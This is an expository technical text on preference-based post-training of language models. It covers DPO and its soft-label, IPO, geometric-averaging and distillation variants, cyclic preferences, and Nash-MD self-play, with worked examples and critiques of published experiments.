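| Reward | Yang and colleagues, 600 steps | Yang and colleagues, 1,100 steps | Shen and colleagues, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 | 54.8 |
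| Separate scores, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 | 55.6 |
| Ranks of separate scores, GOPO | – | – | 53.5 |
| Tournaments | 41.2 to 52.3 | 46.0 to 55.1 | 57.8 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 | 61.5 |
| Win rates for each criterion, MatrixReward | – | – | 63.0 |

Two of the earlier claims did not hold here. Tournaments scored 3.7 points below all pairs, and ranking scored slightly below GRPO. The set-ups differ in ways that may matter. For example, Choi and colleagues ranked the outputs of a trained Bradley–Terry evaluator, while Shen and colleagues ranked scores that a prompted language model gave against written criteria. But if a reward has done better only in experiments by the team that proposed it, that isn't yet a good reason to change a training pipeline. The same is true of MatrixReward's 1.5-point lead over all pairs.

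Comparing responses, rather than scoring them separately, has better support, since it did better in most of these tests. When Shen and colleagues filled their table with separate scores and left the rest of the method unchanged, the average fell from 63.0 to 57.9.

However, the advantage varied widely across the four benchmarks. Generators trained with win rates over all pairs scored higher than those trained using GRPO with separate scores by 19 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 8 points on Arena-Hard, but by only 0.2 on WildBench, and they scored 0.4 lower on WritingBench. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard grade a model by comparing its responses with another model's, and the same evaluator made those comparisons and supplied the training rewards. The generators trained on comparisons were therefore rewarded in nearly the same way as they were tested, so part of the 19-point gain may reflect this evaluator's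 particular biases when comparing two responses.

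## Using the probability as a training target

All the rewards in that comparison need reinforcement learning, so the software has to sample responses and call the evaluator throughout training. A preference probability can instead be used in the loss as the label on a pair of responses. Training then resembles ordinary supervised learning, and the evaluator can label all the pairs before it starts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived the loss that made this practical. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce reinforcement learning pipelines, and that it took until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that worked with the new loss.

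### From a reward to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the previous section's formula for the best generator's odds between two responses. The sum Z, which nobody can compute for a real generator, has already cancelled there. Solving the formula for the reward gap R(y) − R(y') gives the quantity h below. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preference probability is the sigmoid of that gap, so

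P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(h), where h = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − β log[π*(y' | x)/π_ref(y' | x)].

The preference probability now depends only on the two models, not on the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces π* with the generator being trained and fits σ(h) to the recorded choices. If y was preferred, the loss is −log σ(h), the same cross-entropy loss used to train a Bradley–Terry evaluator.

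The quantity h, the *scaled gap*, is zero at the start, when the generator and the reference model are identical. It grows as training raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. Computing it requires the log probabilities of the two existing responses under both models. The generator is now in effect a Bradley–Terry evaluator that gives a response the score β log(π/π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, scores of this form can represent any Bradley–Terry preferences.

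The gradient of the loss is

−β · σ(−h) · (∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)),

where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. As in the gradient for reasoning evaluators, the factor σ(−h) is the probability given to the wrong response, so misranked pairs count most. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor, the generator could degenerate. With the factor in place, models of up to 6 billion parameters did at least as well as models trained with PPO on controlling sentiment, summarization and dialogue.

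### What becomes of a probability of 0.8

DPO as first published uses hard labels. Suppose an evaluator gives A a 0.8 probability of beating B, and this is the only pair in the training data. The simplest option is to round the 0.8 to 1 and train on −log σ(h). This loss keeps falling as h grows, so it has no finite optimum. Its gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, so h keeps growing until training ends.

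The software can also keep the 0.8 as a soft label:

−0.8 log σ(h) − 0.2 log σ(−h).

This is *soft-label DPO*, also known as conservative DPO. The derivative with respect to h is σ(h) − 0.8, which is zero when σ(h) = 0.8, so the scaled gap settles at log 4, or 1.39. At β = 0.1, a scaled gap of this size multiplies the generator's odds of writing A rather than B by about a million, as the log-odds reward did. If the gap is already wider, training narrows it.

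Identity preference optimization (IPO) gives a much smaller gap. Its reward is the win rate, so at its optimum h equals the difference between two win rates. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues turned this into a squared loss on recorded choices. Up to a constant factor, it is (h − 1/2)² when A wins and (h + 1/2)² when B wins. If A wins with probability p, the expected loss is

p(h − 1/2)² + (1 − p)(h + 1/2)² = h² − (2p − 1)h + 1/4,

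which is lowest at h = (2p − 1)/2. For p = 0.8, the scaled gap settles at 0.3, which gives the same odds as the win-rate reward. Rounding the label to 1 only moves the target to 0.5, so even then the gap stays finite. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes hard-label IPO as training with one soft label for every pair, σ(1/2) or 0.62, regardless of what the evaluator said about that pair.

*Geometric averaging*, from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), uses the 0.8 differently. In the DPO loss, it replaces the winner's probability π(A) with π(A)^0.8 · π(B)^0.2, and the loser's probability π(B) with π(A)^0.2 · π(B)^0.8, for both the generator and the reference model. The log of the first product minus the log of the second is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the original difference, so the loss becomes

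−log σ((2p − 1)h).

When p = 0.5, this loss is log 2 whatever the generator does, so an evenly matched pair produces no gradient. For any p above 0.5, the probability affects the size of the gradient, but the loss still has no finite optimum.

The table compares the negative derivatives of the losses with respect to h, with the IPO losses scaled as above. A positive number means that training widens the gap in favour of A, and a negative number means that training narrows it.

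| Loss | Gradient formula | h = 0 | h = 1.39 | h = 3 | Gap settles at | Even pair, h = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard label | 1 − σ(h) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | no limit | 0.20 |
| DPO, soft label | p − σ(h) | 0.30 | 0 | −0.15 | 1.39 | −0.30 |
| IPO, hard label | 1 − 2h | 1.00 | −1.77 | −5.00 | 0.50 | −1.77 |
| IPO, soft label | (2p − 1) − 2h | 0.60 | −2.17 | −5.40 | 0.30 | −2.77 |
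| Geometric averaging | (2p − 1)(1 − σ((2p − 1)h)) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.09 | no limit | 0 |

The last column shows a disagreement about what a 0.5 means. At 0.5, soft-label DPO pulls the generator back towards the reference model's odds, which the geometric-averaging paper calls unnecessary. The pull is reasonable if the 0.5 reflects a real split among readers, because there is then no reason for the generator to favour either response more than the reference model does. If the evaluator outputs 0.5 because it can't judge the pair, leaving the generator unchanged seems wiser.

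Sampling a label is also different from rounding the probability. If the software draws a new label each time it visits the pair, with an 80% chance of recording a win for A, the average loss equals the soft-label loss and the gap again approaches 1.39. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares sampled and soft labels for classifiers trained on annotators' votes. Both have the same expected objective, but sampling adds variance to the gradient, and the variance grows with disagreement. For a preference pair, it is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.16 when p is 0.8, and zero when p is 0 or 1.

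### When the gaps have to add up

With three responses, the scaled gaps aren't independent, because each is the difference between two of the generator's scores. No set of scores fits the running example's probabilities exactly, even if a pairwise evaluator provides them as labels. If all pairs are equally common, soft-label DPO therefore converges to the same compromise as a Bradley–Terry evaluator, with a gap of 0.71 between A and B instead of 1.39.

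IPO has the same constraint, but the compromise is the intended result. The gaps equal the differences between the win rates, 0.167 for A over B and 0.067 for B over C. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that fitting individual choices produces these gaps, provided that both responses in each pair come independently from the same policy. If developers select the pairs another way, the fitted gaps may not match win rates against that policy.

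Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *DPO Unchained* that losses of this kind are compatible with a much wider class of models of human choice than Bradley–Terry, including models in which people may decline to choose. Their only experiment is a toy one, so it is still unclear whether this helps in practice.

### Do soft labels produce better text?

The geometric-averaging paper has the most detailed comparison. Its team trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model from 2023, on labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. To get the labels, they took the larger model's probabilities for "(1)" and "(2)" and averaged over both response orders. In the existing datasets, most of these labels fell between 0.95 and 1, so hard and soft labels differed little. The team therefore built closer pairs by matching each dataset's preferred response with a new one from PaLM 2-L. This gave about 93,000 pairs for summarizing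 Reddit posts, 44,000 for helpfulness, 42,000 for harmlessness and 60,000 for planning everyday activities. They also made two subsets of the planning data with fewer confident labels. One of these, "skewed", leaves out all labels of 0.8 or above.

The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which PaLM 2-L preferred the trained generator's response to its own.

| Data | DPO, hard | DPO, soft | DPO, geometric | IPO, hard | IPO, soft | IPO, geometric |
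|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 | 20.4 | 19.7 | 21.9 |
| Helpfulness | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 91.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 |
| Harmlessness | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 81.9 | 87.2 |
| Planning | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 | 56.2 | 55.2 | 58.7 |
| Planning, skewed | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 54.1 |
| Planning, stairs | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 58.4 | 56.1 | 61.0 |

Geometric averaging did best in every row within both families, and soft-label DPO did worse than hard-label DPO in five of the six rows. On the skewed planning data it scored 16 points lower, even though soft labels carry the most information there.

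The gains from geometric averaging are less certain than their consistency suggests. Each setting was run with one random seed, so the significance test covers variation between prompts but not between training runs. The experiments also used PaLM 2-L to produce the labels, select the best checkpoint of each run and evaluate the result. Averaging PaLM 2-L's probabilities instead of counting wins reduces the gain over hard-label DPO on the planning data from 2.3 points to 1.

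β differed between the methods as well. On all but the Reddit data, geometric averaging had a β of 0.3, and hard-label and soft-label DPO had 0.1. At the start of training, geometric averaging and soft-label DPO have the same gradient in h, p − 1/2. Multiplying by β gives the initial push on the log probabilities, which for a label of 0.8 is 0.09 with geometric averaging, 0.05 with hard labels and 0.03 with soft labels. Tests on the planning data did favour a β of 0.3 for geometric averaging and 0.1 for hard-label DPO, but there was no such search for soft-label DPO.

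The weak IPO results on planning may have a simpler cause. The paper's formula for IPO multiplies the gap by β but still sets the target at 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, the value used for planning, this makes the target for the unscaled gap ten times as large as in the original loss. The formula may only be a misprint, but if the training code followed it, those columns don't show results for standard IPO.

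### Is a good fit to preferences bad for writing?

The team attributes the failure of soft-label DPO to an *objective mismatch*, meaning that fitting the preference distribution well doesn't guarantee good writing. They illustrate this with a problem that has 100 possible actions, whose reward rises steadily from one end to the other. The 500,000 training samples cluster around actions 20 and 70. Soft-label DPO fitted the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy's most likely action had a low reward. Hard labels and geometric averaging moved the policy towards actions with high rewards. The team's language models always wrote the most likely next token, so the team argues that the text would suffer if a poor token were the most likely one.

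A smaller example shows how such a peak arises. Suppose the reference model writes B nine times as often as A, and A beats B with probability 0.8. At β = 1, the soft-label optimum multiplies the odds of A by 4, so the generator writes A 31% of the time and B 69%. Choosing the most likely response then always gives B, which loses to A in four comparisons out of five. This follows from the objective at β = 1, because the KL penalty keeps the generator close to a reference model that mostly writes B. At β = 0.1, the same label multiplies the odds by about a million, making A far more likely than B.

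The 100-action problem corresponds to β = 1, while β was 0.1 or 0.5 for the language models. The mismatch that the problem illustrates is therefore much weaker at those values, at least if training comes near its optimum.

There is better evidence that a generator can fit preferences well and still write worse responses. The team used the trained generators as evaluators on pairs of plans, reading off σ(h). All methods did well on pairs like those in training. When one response came from another model instead, hard-label DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 61.6% for GPT-4 and 66.3% for GPT-3.5. Soft-label DPO was the most accurate on average, yet it wrote worse plans than the other two methods. This supports the observation but not the explanation, because a generator that changed too little in training would show the same pattern. Running soft-label DPO with a smaller β, and with sampled instead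 of most likely tokens, would help to tell the two explanations apart.

### Preference strength

*Preference-Strength-Aware Self-Improving Alignment with Generative Preference Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the size of the labels matters. It defines *preference strength* as the evaluator's probability for the winning response. Its loss, PSO, is soft-label DPO with rescaled labels, though the paper describes it as a way of reweighting pairs. In the experiment, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each prompt and also judged them, using the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters, averaged over both orders of the responses.

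Its probabilities were too close to 0.5, so Zhai and colleagues raised them with

new label = η + (p − 0.5)(1 − η)/0.5,

where they choose η between 0.5 and 1. With η = 0.7, for example, 0.8 becomes 0.88 and 0.6 becomes 0.76. The formula also turns 0.5 into 0.7, so a perfect tie becomes a clear win for whichever response the software happens to list as the winner. This breaks the symmetry that a preference probability should have, though it affects few pairs here because the software keeps only the strongest of the ten pairs for each prompt.

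Training on rescaled soft labels raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.9% to 43.7%. On the same kind of data, hard-label DPO reached 41.7%, and soft labels without the rescaling reached 35.7%. The 2-point difference between rescaled and hard labels is within sampling error for 805 prompts, but the rescaled labels did produce shorter responses, with an average length of 1,993 against 2,275. A label of 0.6 sets a target of only 0.41 for the scaled gap, so the generator learns little from an overly cautious evaluator. Calibration matters more with soft labels than with hard labels, which depend only on whether the probability is above or below 0.5.

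Zhai and colleagues found a much larger benefit in a test with TinyLlama, a small open model, on questions about baking and academic life. The evaluator had learned from human comparisons on other topics. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the PSO-trained generator's responses to the starting model's in 75% of cases on baking and 70% on academia. For a generator trained with DPO on hard labels from a similar evaluator, the figures were 43% and 47%. They ran each method with four seeds. Soft labels may help more when the evaluator is less reliable, but differences between the two pipelines could also explain part of the gap.

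Recent work on ordinary classification is more favourable to soft labels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on the full distribution of annotators' answers fit that distribution better, could train longer without overfitting and lost no accuracy. But predicting the distribution is the goal for these classifiers, whereas for a generator trained with DPO, predicting the right probability for a pair is only a means to writing responses that people prefer.

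Other losses use the strength of the preference to set the required gap instead of fitting the probability. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes ODPO, which requires a wider gap for pairs with a larger difference in quality. A simple version is −log σ(h − δ), where δ grows with the evaluator's score difference. Like hard-label DPO, it has no finite optimum, but pairs with a large δ keep a strong gradient for longer. The survey also describes versions of DPO that give ties their own probability instead of treating a tie as half a win.

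### Copying an evaluator's score gaps

If the evaluator gives each response a score, there is no need to turn the scores into a probability first. At the optimum under the KL penalty, h equals the difference between the two rewards, so one can train the generator to make them equal:

(h − [r(x, y) − r(x, y')])².

Fisch and colleagues proposed this *reward-model distillation* in *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024). It doesn't require labeling either response as the winner, because swapping y and y' leaves the loss unchanged. An evaluator probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score difference of 1.39, so the scaled gap converges to the same value as in soft-label DPO.

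The two losses weight pairs differently before training converges. If the evaluator gives a pair a probability of 0.999, the score difference is 6.91, and at h = 0 the squared loss has five times the gradient it has for a pair at 0.8. With soft-label DPO the ratio is only 1.7, since the gradient can't exceed 1. A few overconfident scores can therefore dominate early distillation with the squared loss, although training to convergence with either loss would reproduce them in full.

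Distillation performed about as well as earlier methods when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better than DPO and IPO when they were biased. It depends on a reliable evaluator, as the later version, *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, acknowledges. Fisch and colleagues therefore added a pessimistic variant, which trains the generator to improve as much as possible under the least favourable evaluator in a family whose members are all consistent enough with the recorded choices. They showed that this amounts to adding another KL term to the loss.

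### Keeping the best and the worst

Many developers use the evaluator only to choose the training pairs. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which trains models to reframe how people explain events, is a typical example. The software samples several candidates per prompt, an evaluator scores them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates become the winner and loser for DPO. The team drops pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.5, as well as near-duplicates, then trains on the remaining pairs without using the scores.

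Selecting pairs with wide gaps reduces labelling errors. If the evaluator is calibrated, rounding a probability of 0.8 to a definite preference records the wrong winner in 20% of cases, compared with 5% at 0.95. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that estimate 20–40% of preferences are incorrect or ambiguous, and a study in which 10% more noise could lower DPO's win rate by 30%.

Discarding the probability also has drawbacks. In the running example, A has the highest win rate and C the lowest, so the software keeps A and C. The evaluator gives A only a 0.6 probability of beating C, but hard-label DPO keeps widening the gap between them throughout training. The loss never includes the stronger comparison, A against B at 0.8. This can't happen with a Bradley–Terry evaluator, because the responses with the highest and lowest scores always form its most confident pair. With a pairwise evaluator, it's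 better to select pairs by their probabilities, as Zhai and colleagues do.

Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses also favours responses that the evaluator misjudges. Suppose five responses are equally good, and the evaluator's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest and lowest scores will differ by 1.16 on average, so the difference would usually pass a 0.5 threshold and the generator would learn a meaningless preference. Sampling more candidates makes this problem worse because the expected difference grows.

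### Why the preferred response can become less likely

DPO can make the winner less likely, even though its gradient raises the winner's log probability and lowers the loser's, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. Suppose the reference model writes A, B and C a third of the time each, and training compares only A and B. After training, one generator writes them with probabilities 0.6, 0.06 and 0.34, and another with 0.2, 0.02 and 0.78. Both write A ten times as often as B, so they have the same loss. The first has a win rate of 0.544 against the reference model, and the second has 0.448, which is worse than before training. The second generator's probability of writing A fell from 0.333 to 0.2, and all the probability that A and B lost went to C.

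In the toy generator, which has a separate log-weight for each response, a DPO step always makes A more likely, because it raises A's weight, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. In a real generator, the responses share parameters, so if A and B have much of their wording in common, a change that makes B much less likely may also make A somewhat less likely, while the gap between them still widens. Soft labels and IPO limit how far the gap grows, but neither determines how likely A itself becomes.

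Hard-label DPO lowered the probabilities of both winners and losers in the two datasets examined in the geometric averaging paper. The paper doesn't treat this as a fault in open-ended writing, where better responses may lie outside the training pairs. It is more worrying in mathematics or code, where the winner may be one of few correct answers.

D’Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that the right direction depends on the generator. If it already writes better responses than the winners in the data, raising their probability makes it worse. Their loss for good winners, APO-zero, is

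−σ(r_w) + σ(r_l), with r = β log(π/π_ref),

so it pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down separately. A second loss, APO-down, lowers both, the loser more than the winner.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 prompts and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. When GPT-4 Turbo had written the winners by revising the generator's own responses, APO-zero gained 2.9 points on average over 18 checkpoints, while DPO lost 1.7 and APO-down lost 5.2. When most winners came from weaker models, APO-down gained 0.6 points, while DPO lost 0.7 and APO-zero lost 2.0. Both results fit the argument. But on pairs that the generator had written itself, APO-zero's average gain was 0.0 and DPO's was 0.6, so pushing the winner's probability up didn't help there. Other remedies keep the DPO loss and add a term. Liu and colleagues cite Cal-DPO, which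 prevents the winner's probability from falling by tying the generator's implicit scores to the true rewards.

### When fresh samples matter more than soft labels

These labels, however precise, can't correct a response that isn't in the data. If the generator has drifted to writing C 78% of the time, changing A's label against B from 1 to 0.8 doesn't correct that. New samples from the generator will mostly contain C, so the evaluator can compare it with A. Standard DPO trains on a fixed dataset, but *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes online variants as repeatedly collecting new pairs from the policy during training.

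D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used hard-label DPO to compare the two sources of responses. Pairs written by the generator gave a best gain of 4.0 points on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, against 1.1 for existing responses by other models. On the August version, the best gains were 5.2 and 4.3, and the existing responses had a slightly higher average over all checkpoints. Fresh samples should help most in a case like this, where about 80% of the existing winners came from models weaker than the generator. The generator's pairs were all sampled before training, so the experiment doesn't measure the further benefit of sampling again as the generator changes.

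Zhai and colleagues tested both changes with TinyLlama. On baking questions, training with DPO on a fixed set of human comparisons gave a win rate of 31%. A hard-label method that sampled responses to the new questions reached 43%, and PSO, which also kept the probabilities, reached 75%. On academic questions the figures were 43%, 47% and 70%. Here the soft labels seem to have mattered more than the fresh samples, the reverse of what we would expect from the argument about drift. But the fixed set contained no questions on either topic, so the first gain also includes the effect of new prompts, and the second gain is subject to the uncertainties already described.

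In another geometric-averaging experiment, the generator produced two new responses per prompt during training, and an evaluator of the same size labelled them. Geometric averaging again beat the other DPO losses. Two responses from the same generator are often close in quality, so many labels are near 50%, where rounding to 0 or 1 loses the most information. The evaluator's probability is therefore more useful when responses are freshly sampled, provided that the evaluator remains accurate as the generator's responses change.

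## Cyclic preferences and training towards an equilibrium

When the generator supplies both responses in a comparison, its opponent changes as it trains, so a win rate against the current generator may not hold against a later one. This matters little if one response beats all the others (is preferred to each with probability above 0.5), because it wins whatever the opponent writes. But preferences can also be *intransitive*: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Every response then loses to some other response, and a generator trained to beat its latest opponent can cycle among them. Several methods therefore treat training as a game between two policies and aim for its equilibrium.

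### How consistent people produce a cycle

Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, each of whom ranks three responses without any inconsistency:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. An evaluator that predicts the share of people who prefer one response to another therefore gives each of these preferences a probability of 2/3, and the probabilities form a cycle. The cycle comes from averaging over people, an effect voting theorists have known since the 18th century as Condorcet's paradox. A Bradley–Terry evaluator trained on equal numbers of each comparison would give all three responses the same score and predict 0.5 for every pair.

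Generators can form a cycle even when everyone agrees on the order of the individual responses. Munos and colleagues also give an example with nine responses, numbered by quality from 1 to 9, where the better one always wins. One generator writes responses 2, 4 and 9 equally often, a second does the same with 1, 6 and 8, and a third with 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Response 9 is still the best, and a generator that could write any of the nine would end the cycle by always writing it.

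### The preference game

In the preference game, two policies, π and π', each write a response to the same prompt. The payoff to π is its win rate against π', written P(π ≻ π'), and π' gets the remainder, 1 − P(π ≻ π'). A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Since the game treats both players alike and their payoffs always sum to 1, there is an equilibrium in which both use the same policy,

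π* = the policy π that maximizes the minimum over π' of P(π ≻ π').

The equilibrium policy has a win rate of at least 1/2 against every opponent. Munos and colleagues call training towards it *Nash learning from human feedback*.

In the running example, A beats both B and C, so the equilibrium policy always writes A. Now change one number so that C beats A with probability 0.6. The preferences form a cycle, and any policy that always writes the same response loses to another. The equilibrium policy writes A with probability 1/3, B with 1/6 and C with 1/2. Against an opponent that uses this mixture, the win rates are

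- A: 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5
- B: 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/6 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.5
- C: 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 1/6 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.5

No response has a win rate above 0.5 against the equilibrium policy, so no policy does either. With three responses in a cycle, each one's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the most weight because A beats B by the widest margin, which makes A the most attractive choice for an opponent, and C beats A. Win rates against a uniform opponent would not show that C gets the most weight, since A's is 0.567 while B's and C's are both 0.467.

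Munos and colleagues also define a version in which each player pays β times its divergence from the reference model. They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(P(y ≻ π* | x)/β) / Z,

which is the formula for the best generator under a KL penalty, except that the win rate is now measured against π* itself. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the equilibrium of the cyclic example is 0.437 for A, 0.196 for B and 0.367 for C.

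With a penalty, the choice of opponent matters even without a cycle. In the original example, the best generator against a uniform opponent wrote A, B and C with probabilities 0.78, 0.15 and 0.08. At the equilibrium of the penalized game, these probabilities are 0.73, 0.08 and 0.19. C becomes more likely than B because the opponent now mostly writes A, and C loses to A less often than B does.

### Does a mixture serve people with different tastes?

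Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium can reflect the diversity of people's preferences better than the response with the highest reward. Their example has three types of people. One type prefers response 2 to response 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and another prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent about the other two pairs. If these types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, response 1 gets a slightly higher Bradley–Terry score than the others, so a generator that maximizes the score always writes it. The equilibrium policy writes responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. If the type that prefers 2 to 1 grows to just over a third of the population, the highest-scoring response switches from 1 to 2, but the equilibrium barely changes.

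The contrast depends on leaving out the KL penalty. The fitted scores in this example are only 0.03 apart, so ordinary reward training with a uniform reference model and β = 0.1 would produce a model that gives the responses 45%, 23% and 32% of the time, which is less even than the equilibrium but still a mixture.

A mixture also answers each person at random. In the example with three rankings, a generator that writes A, B and C equally often gives each person their first, second and last choices a third of the time each. Always writing A gives one person their first choice, one their second and one their last, so the average outcome is the same but less evenly shared. A system that could find out who was asking, or what they wanted, could give all three people their first choice every time.

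Disagreement alone doesn't produce a mixture either. If 60% of people always prefer A to B and 40% always prefer B to A, the unpenalized equilibrium is to write A every time, and the minority never gets its preferred response. The equilibrium mixes responses only when no single response is preferred at least half the time against each of the others, so training towards it is a poor substitute for a method designed to represent minorities.

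### Real cycles and noisy verdicts

The case for an equilibrium is also weaker if the cycles come from the evaluator. An evaluator that picked winners at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible combinations of three verdicts are cycles. Even when the true preferences have a strict order, an evaluator whose verdicts are each correct 70% of the time, independently of the others, would produce cycles in 21% of triples. At 90% accuracy, it would still do so in 9%. A count of cyclic verdicts therefore overstates intransitivity unless one repeats the comparisons, with the responses in both orders, and checks that the same cycle returns.

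Two published sets of win rates can be checked for cycles among whole generators. Munos and colleagues had PaLM 2 Large compare 14 summarization models, with 2,000 samples for each pair. Only two of the 364 triples form a cycle, and every win rate in those cycles is within 1.2 percentage points of 50%, which is within sampling error. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used PairRM, the pairwise evaluator from 2023, to compare 11 chat models. None of the 165 triples forms a cycle, although PairRM's design doesn't rule cycles out.

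PairRM's win rates even come close to fitting the Bradley–Terry model. The strongest of the 11 models beats a middle-ranked model with probability 0.719, and that model beats the weakest with probability 0.651. Under Bradley–Terry, these two probabilities imply that the strongest model beats the weakest with probability 0.827, and the actual figure is 0.809.

Cycles between individual responses could still be common, because cycles in opposite directions on different prompts cancel out in an average. Munos and colleagues also note that researchers have long disagreed about whether individual people have intransitive preferences. But these win rates give little reason to expect that developers' generators will beat one another in a cycle. The stronger practical reason to study the game is that the opponent changes during training whether or not there are cycles.

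### Why self-play can circle

The simplest way to look for the equilibrium is *self-play*, in which the generator is its own opponent. Each round of the *multiplicative-weights* update multiplies the probability of every response by exp(η × the response's win rate against the current generator), then divides by the sum Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. The step size η controls how far the generator moves in each round.

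In the cyclic example, this moves the generator away from the equilibrium. Starting from a uniform policy with η = 2, the probabilities become 0.379, 0.310 and 0.310, and the divergence KL(π* ‖ π) rises from 0.087 to 0.092. The divergence also rises from any other starting point except the equilibrium. Every policy has a win rate of 1/2 against π*, so one round changes the divergence by log Z − η/2. The generator's average win rate against itself is also 1/2, and the exponential function is convex, so Z is at least exp(η/2) and the change is never negative.

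The average of all the generator's past versions approaches the equilibrium if the step size is small enough. For a large language model, using that average would take a lot of computing resources, because it means storing every version and drawing one at random for each response.

### Nash-MD step by step

Munos and colleagues designed *Nash-MD* so that the latest generator itself converges. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that includes multiplicative weights. Instead of its exact copy, the generator faces a blend of itself and the reference model. Each round begins by constructing this opponent, a *geometric mixture*:

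π_mix(y | x) is proportional to π_t(y | x)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y | x)^(ηβ),

where π_t is the generator in round t. Suppose that in the cyclic example the generator writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the reference model is uniform, β is 0.1 and η is 2.5. The exponents are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the mixture writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.704, 0.148 and 0.148.

Next, the evaluator supplies each response's win rate against the mixture: 0.530 for A, 0.318 for B and 0.541 for C. The update then reweights the mixture by these win rates:

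π_{t+1}(y | x) is proportional to π_mix(y | x) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_mix | x)).

The new probabilities are 0.746 for A, 0.093 for B and 0.161 for C. The generator writes A less often, partly because of the pull towards the reference model and partly because C is the better choice against an opponent that mostly writes A.

The convergence proof follows the divergence between the equilibrium of the penalized game and the current generator. In one round,

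KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The factor 1 − ηβ comes from mixing in the reference model, and 2η² bounds the error from the finite step size. The win rates don't increase the bound, because π* can't lose the penalized game to any opponent, including the mixture. If the step size shrinks as η = 2/(β(t + 2)), the divergence after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). With this schedule, the opponent starts as the reference model alone and gradually becomes more like the generator.

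The bound falls in proportion to 1/T, but it starts high when the penalty is small. With β = 0.1, it takes about 8,000 rounds to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1. With β = 0.008, the value used in the summarization experiment below, the bound is still 12.5 after 10,000 rounds, which guarantees very little.

The proof also assumes an exact update over all possible responses. For language models, Munos and colleagues take one policy-gradient step per round, with the preference probability minus 1/2 as the reward and a KL penalty. They approximate the mixture token by token, by averaging the two models' log probabilities for the next token with weight λ on the reference model, rescaling the result and sampling from it. The resulting distribution over whole responses differs from the mixture in the theorem, and they leave the effect of this to future work.

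### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues trained generators for 10,000 steps to summarize Reddit posts, using their 3-billion-parameter pairwise evaluator. At λ = 0 a generator trains by plain self-play, and at λ = 1 it trains against the fixed starting model. The baseline generator was trained with reinforcement learning on a single-score evaluator of the same size as the pairwise one. They used PaLM 2 Large to compare the generators' summaries. The table gives each generator's win rate in per cent.

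| Weight λ on the reference model | against the starting model | against self-play | against the single-score baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3 | 50.0 | 48.9 |
| 0.125 | 98.2 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 0.25 | 98.9 | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| 0.375 | 98.7 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| 0.5 | 98.5 | 49.9 | 50.1 |
| 0.625 | 98.2 | 45.1 | 43.6 |
| 0.75 | 96.5 | 31.0 | 28.4 |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3 | 21.1 | 14.8 |

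They conclude that values of λ from 0.125 to 0.375 consistently beat both extremes. The advantage over a fixed opponent is large, but the advantage over self-play is less consistent. The difference between λ = 0.25 and self-play was within the sampling error of up to 2.3 points, yet the settings on either side of 0.25 clearly beat self-play. A smooth effect of λ wouldn't produce this pattern, so differences between training runs may account for much of it.

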